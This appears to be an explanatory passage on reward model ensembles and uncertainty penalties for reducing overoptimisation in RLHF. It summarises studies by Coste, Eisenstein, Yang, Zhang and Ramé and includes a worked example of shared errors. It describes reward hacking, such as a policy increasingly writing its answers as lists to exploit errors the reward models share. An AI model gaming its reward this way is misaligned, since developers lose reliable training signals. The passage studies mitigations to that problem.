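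A last-layer Laplace approximation gives the variance of the reward without separate reward models, using the same formula as for a classifier's logits. The penalty is then larger for answers whose features are less like those in the preference data.

Thomas Coste and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judgment, so they could detect overoptimisation, where the score used for selection or training rises while the gold score falls. When the system picked the highest-scoring of many answers, the conservative ensemble scores practically eliminated overoptimisation and improved gold scores by up to 70%. In reinforcement learning, the ensemble scores reduced overoptimisation, and combining them with a small penalty for moving away from the original language model prevented it.

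Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) reached a less optimistic conclusion in *Helping or Herding?* Their reward models performed similarly on familiar data but gave different scores to the new answers that the language model produced during training. Ensembles reduced reward hacking, especially when the members had been pretrained separately and not just fine-tuned from different random seeds. They did not eliminate it, because all the members shared some errors. When the language model was trained for helpfulness, for instance, it increasingly wrote its answers as lists.

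The example with 16 equally good answers shows why this happens. Averaging five reward models with fully independent errors reduces the average overrating from 1.8 to 0.8. If all five share 64% of each model's error variance, the average overrating falls only to 1.5. The disagreement penalty doesn't help with the shared part because shared errors don't make the models disagree, just as an ensemble of classifiers can't flag a blind spot common to its members.

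Later work has mostly tried to get similar benefits with less computation. In 2024, Adam Yang and colleagues applied Laplace-LoRA to reward models and found that penalising uncertain rewards reduced overoptimisation when picking the best of many answers. Xiaoying Zhang and colleagues estimated uncertainty from a reward model's last-layer features, without an ensemble. Alexandre Ramé and colleagues developed WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models into one. It needs only one pass per answer, but it leaves no disagreement between models to measure.

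Some of the shared errors probably come from the preference data. If raters tend to favour long answers, every reward model trained on their ratings can learn the same preference, and a more accurate posterior would still contain it. A team can look for these errors by having people rate new answers throughout training, including answers on which all the reward models agree.
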